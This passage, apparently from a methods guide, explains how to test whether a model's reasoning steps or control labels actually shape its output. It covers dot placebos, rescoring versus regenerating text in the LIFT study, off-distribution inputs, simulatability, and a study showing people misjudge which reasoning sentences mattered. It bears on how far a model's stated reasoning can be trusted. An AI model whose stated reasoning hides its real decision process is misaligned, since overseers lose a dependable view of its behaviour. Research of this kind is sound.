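A model with 175 billion parameters answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. Using dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning led to about the same accuracy as the original. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one did. Test results for one story generator may therefore not apply to a larger version.

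On some sets, long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) instead replaces the whole reasoning with a single "...", citing evidence that non-repetitive filler gives more reliable measurements. A placebo label should also be short and ordinary.

### Rewriting the text or rescoring it

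After changing a label, the tester can either have the model write a new sentence or keep the old one and calculate its probability under the new label. The second method, rescoring, needs no judges and avoids the randomness of sampling, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used both methods on chains of thought in *LIFT*. They replaced one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, reworded to match the style of the original step, and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. Their main score lets the model write the remaining steps again. The other, which they call static faithfulness, keeps the old steps. If a is the original answer, the scores are

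main score = log p(a | original steps) − log p(a | earlier steps, replaced step, new later steps)

static score = log p(a | original steps) − log p(a | earlier steps, replaced step, old later steps)

The input always includes the question. The logarithms are natural, so a score of 1 means the answer became about 2.7 (e) times less likely.

The main score is usually higher than the static score because replacing a step can change the steps that follow it. Suppose a model works out 3 · 60 = 180 in one step and 180 · 3 = 540 in the next. If someone replaces the first step but leaves the second unchanged, the model can still copy 540 from the second step. The static score will then be close to zero even if the model relied on the first step to write the second.

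Before the training that gives *LIFT* its name, the main score was higher than the static score in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of simple arithmetic problems, where the main score was 1.04 and the static score was 2.05. The static score was probably higher there because a model that writes new steps can correct for the irrelevant fact and recover the right answer, while a model given the old steps has to answer from text that is no longer consistent.

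The same difference can arise in a story. Suppose the label "rivals" precedes three sentences, in which Mara tears down the page, Tobias reports her, and she loses her job. If the tester changes the label to "friends" but keeps the first two sentences, the third may be almost as probable as before, since Tobias has still reported her. If the program rewrites all three sentences under the new label, Mara may not tear down the page at all. Rescoring only the last sentence therefore misses any influence the label has through the earlier ones.

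Rescoring the whole passage from its first word avoids this problem, but it still measures only the probability of the exact wording. The sentence about the torn page might be a hundred times less probable under "friends" because "ripped" is now more probable than "tore". Rescoring would then show a large effect, although judges would find just as much hostility in the new sentences. Rescoring can also miss a change in tone if the original sentence is unusually neutral. "Mara read the list" could be equally probable under both labels even if most other continuations change from hostile to friendly.

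So the tester should generate new sentences to check a claim about hostility, and rescore the original text if the claim is about its exact words. If the results differ, the tester should read the new sentences to find out why.

Large scores need the same check. When Swaroop and colleagues selected training examples, they left out those scoring above 8, because the text was typically incoherent, and those scoring below 0.5, where the model had usually ignored the replaced step or corrected itself.

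Swaroop and colleagues trained models on the remaining examples so that the models would depend more on their reasoning. All the scores rose, including the static one, which the training had not targeted. They report no significant change in accuracy, although Mistral-7B fell from 50 to 41 percent on one set of mathematics problems.

One question described happy hardcore as energetic dance music and funerals as somber, and asked whether it would be unusual to play that music at a funeral. Before the training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly, and replacing any of its four reasoning steps had no effect. After the training, it used three steps, and each scored about 3, meaning that replacing it made the right answer about 20 times less likely. But the question already contained every fact the model needed. Depending more on its reasoning does not always improve a model, because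 it may then abandon a right answer when someone inserts an irrelevant fact.

Swaroop and colleagues call all their scores proxies for faithfulness. They compute a third score by removing a step and everything after it, as Lanham and colleagues did. This adds no replacement text that could distort the score if it were unnatural.

### Labels that don't fit the scene

Random assignment can attach the label "rivals" to a wedding scene and "friends" to a scene of sabotage. If such combinations were rare or absent in the writer's training data, its behaviour may show how it handles unusual inputs rather than how it normally uses its labels.

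Hase and colleagues examined this objection for tests that remove words from a text and measure how a classifier's confidence changes. Critics often say that nobody can tell whether the change came from the missing words or from the strangeness of the shortened text. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a particular trained model, because removing the words did change its output. By the same reasoning, swapping a label measures a real effect even when the result is odd.

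Their own concern is that a word's measured importance may not reflect what the model learned from the data, as readers expect it to. For example, suppose a classifier learned to rate single words as positive or negative, and someone measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special blank that never appeared in training. The classifier never learned how to rate the blank, so its output depends largely on its random starting values and its developers' settings.

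Unfamiliar inputs can also distort the size of an effect. Hase and colleagues trained some classifiers on both complete texts and copies with most of the words removed. These classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones on the shortened texts, but an average of 0.7 points less accurate on complete texts. Removing the apparently important words usually lowered their confidence less than it lowered ordinary classifiers' confidence, and in one comparison the difference was 24 points. The unfamiliar inputs had probably made some words look more important than they were.

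*Thought Branches* found a distortion in the other direction. It inserted foreign sentences into a model's reasoning during decision-making tasks. These were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in another context, and on average they changed the model's decisions very little. The paper also sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and picked those with the intended meaning, such as doubt. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases the model stopped making its original decision. In one task, between 24 and 28 percent of the foreign sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11 percent of the model's own.

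A label that doesn't fit the scene could therefore make the writer look more or less dependent on its labels than it is. There are several remedies:

- Use only openings for which the selector gives both labels a reasonable chance, such as at least 10 percent each. The writer is then more likely to have seen similar combinations.
- Report the effect separately for labels that fit the scene and labels that don't. If the 45-point effect comes almost entirely from weddings labelled "rivals", it says little about ordinary stories.
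- Train the writer on a wider range of combinations, for instance with the checked counterfactual examples from *FAST*. The test then applies to the retrained writer, which may use its labels differently from the old one.

Restricting the openings to ambiguous ones also excludes scenes that point clearly towards one label, where the label may matter least. An effect found only in ambiguous scenes should come with that qualification.

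### Whether the label helps a reader predict the program

The swap test measures how a label affects the text, but not whether a reader learns anything useful from the label. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour. Wiegreffe and colleagues define it as the accuracy of predictions made with the explanation minus the accuracy of those made without it, and trace the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017).

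To test the story generator's labels, readers should predict how a sentence would change under a different label. Two groups read the same openings and the sentences the generator wrote next under various labels. Both are told that the generator will rewrite each sentence under the label "friends", and they predict whether the new version will show rivalry. Only one group sees the original labels. If the sentence about the torn page was written under "rivals", the new version may well be less hostile. If it was written under "colleagues", the hostility more likely came from the story and will remain. Suppose readers who see the labels are right 72 percent of the time and the others 64 percent. The labels' simulatability is the difference, 8 points.

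Asking readers to predict what would change if the label were swapped is a stronger test than only asking them to guess whether the original sentence was hostile. Even a label added after the fact would help them guess hostility, but readers who mistake that label for a cause will predict changes that don't happen. They may therefore do worse on the swap question than readers who never saw the label.

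Explanations can lower a model's accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues had a model predict the correct answers to common-sense questions, with and without explanations. Explanations written by people raised its accuracy by 21 points on one set of questions. Explanations that another model had written alongside its own answers lowered it by 6 points.

People also find it hard to judge which parts of a text influenced a model. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this for reasoning steps, not control labels. The study used 30 reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems. For a chosen sentence, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time, keeping the others, and had the model generate the chosen sentence again. The model always picked its most probable token, so only the removal could change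 the result. Another language model judged whether the sentence's meaning had changed.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a certain sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed version began.

Participants were right 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant reached 48 percent, and people who took longer did no better. On half the questions, at least 50 percent of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time. Accuracy was 37.8 percent for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent for those by Qwen-3.

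One of their questions suggests why the task was so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would pick an earlier sentence that had already given this distance, but the model could do without it because the distance was also in the problem. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which contained no information about the problem. Removing that sentence changed how the reasoning proceeded, and the model began the next sentence by considering what to find first.

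The results show that readers are bad at predicting what happens when one sentence of the reasoning is removed. The reasoning may still have helped them, because Levy and colleagues compared participants with chance rather than with a group that saw no reasoning. A control label may be easier to interpret, since it is a single word that suggests the direction of its effect.
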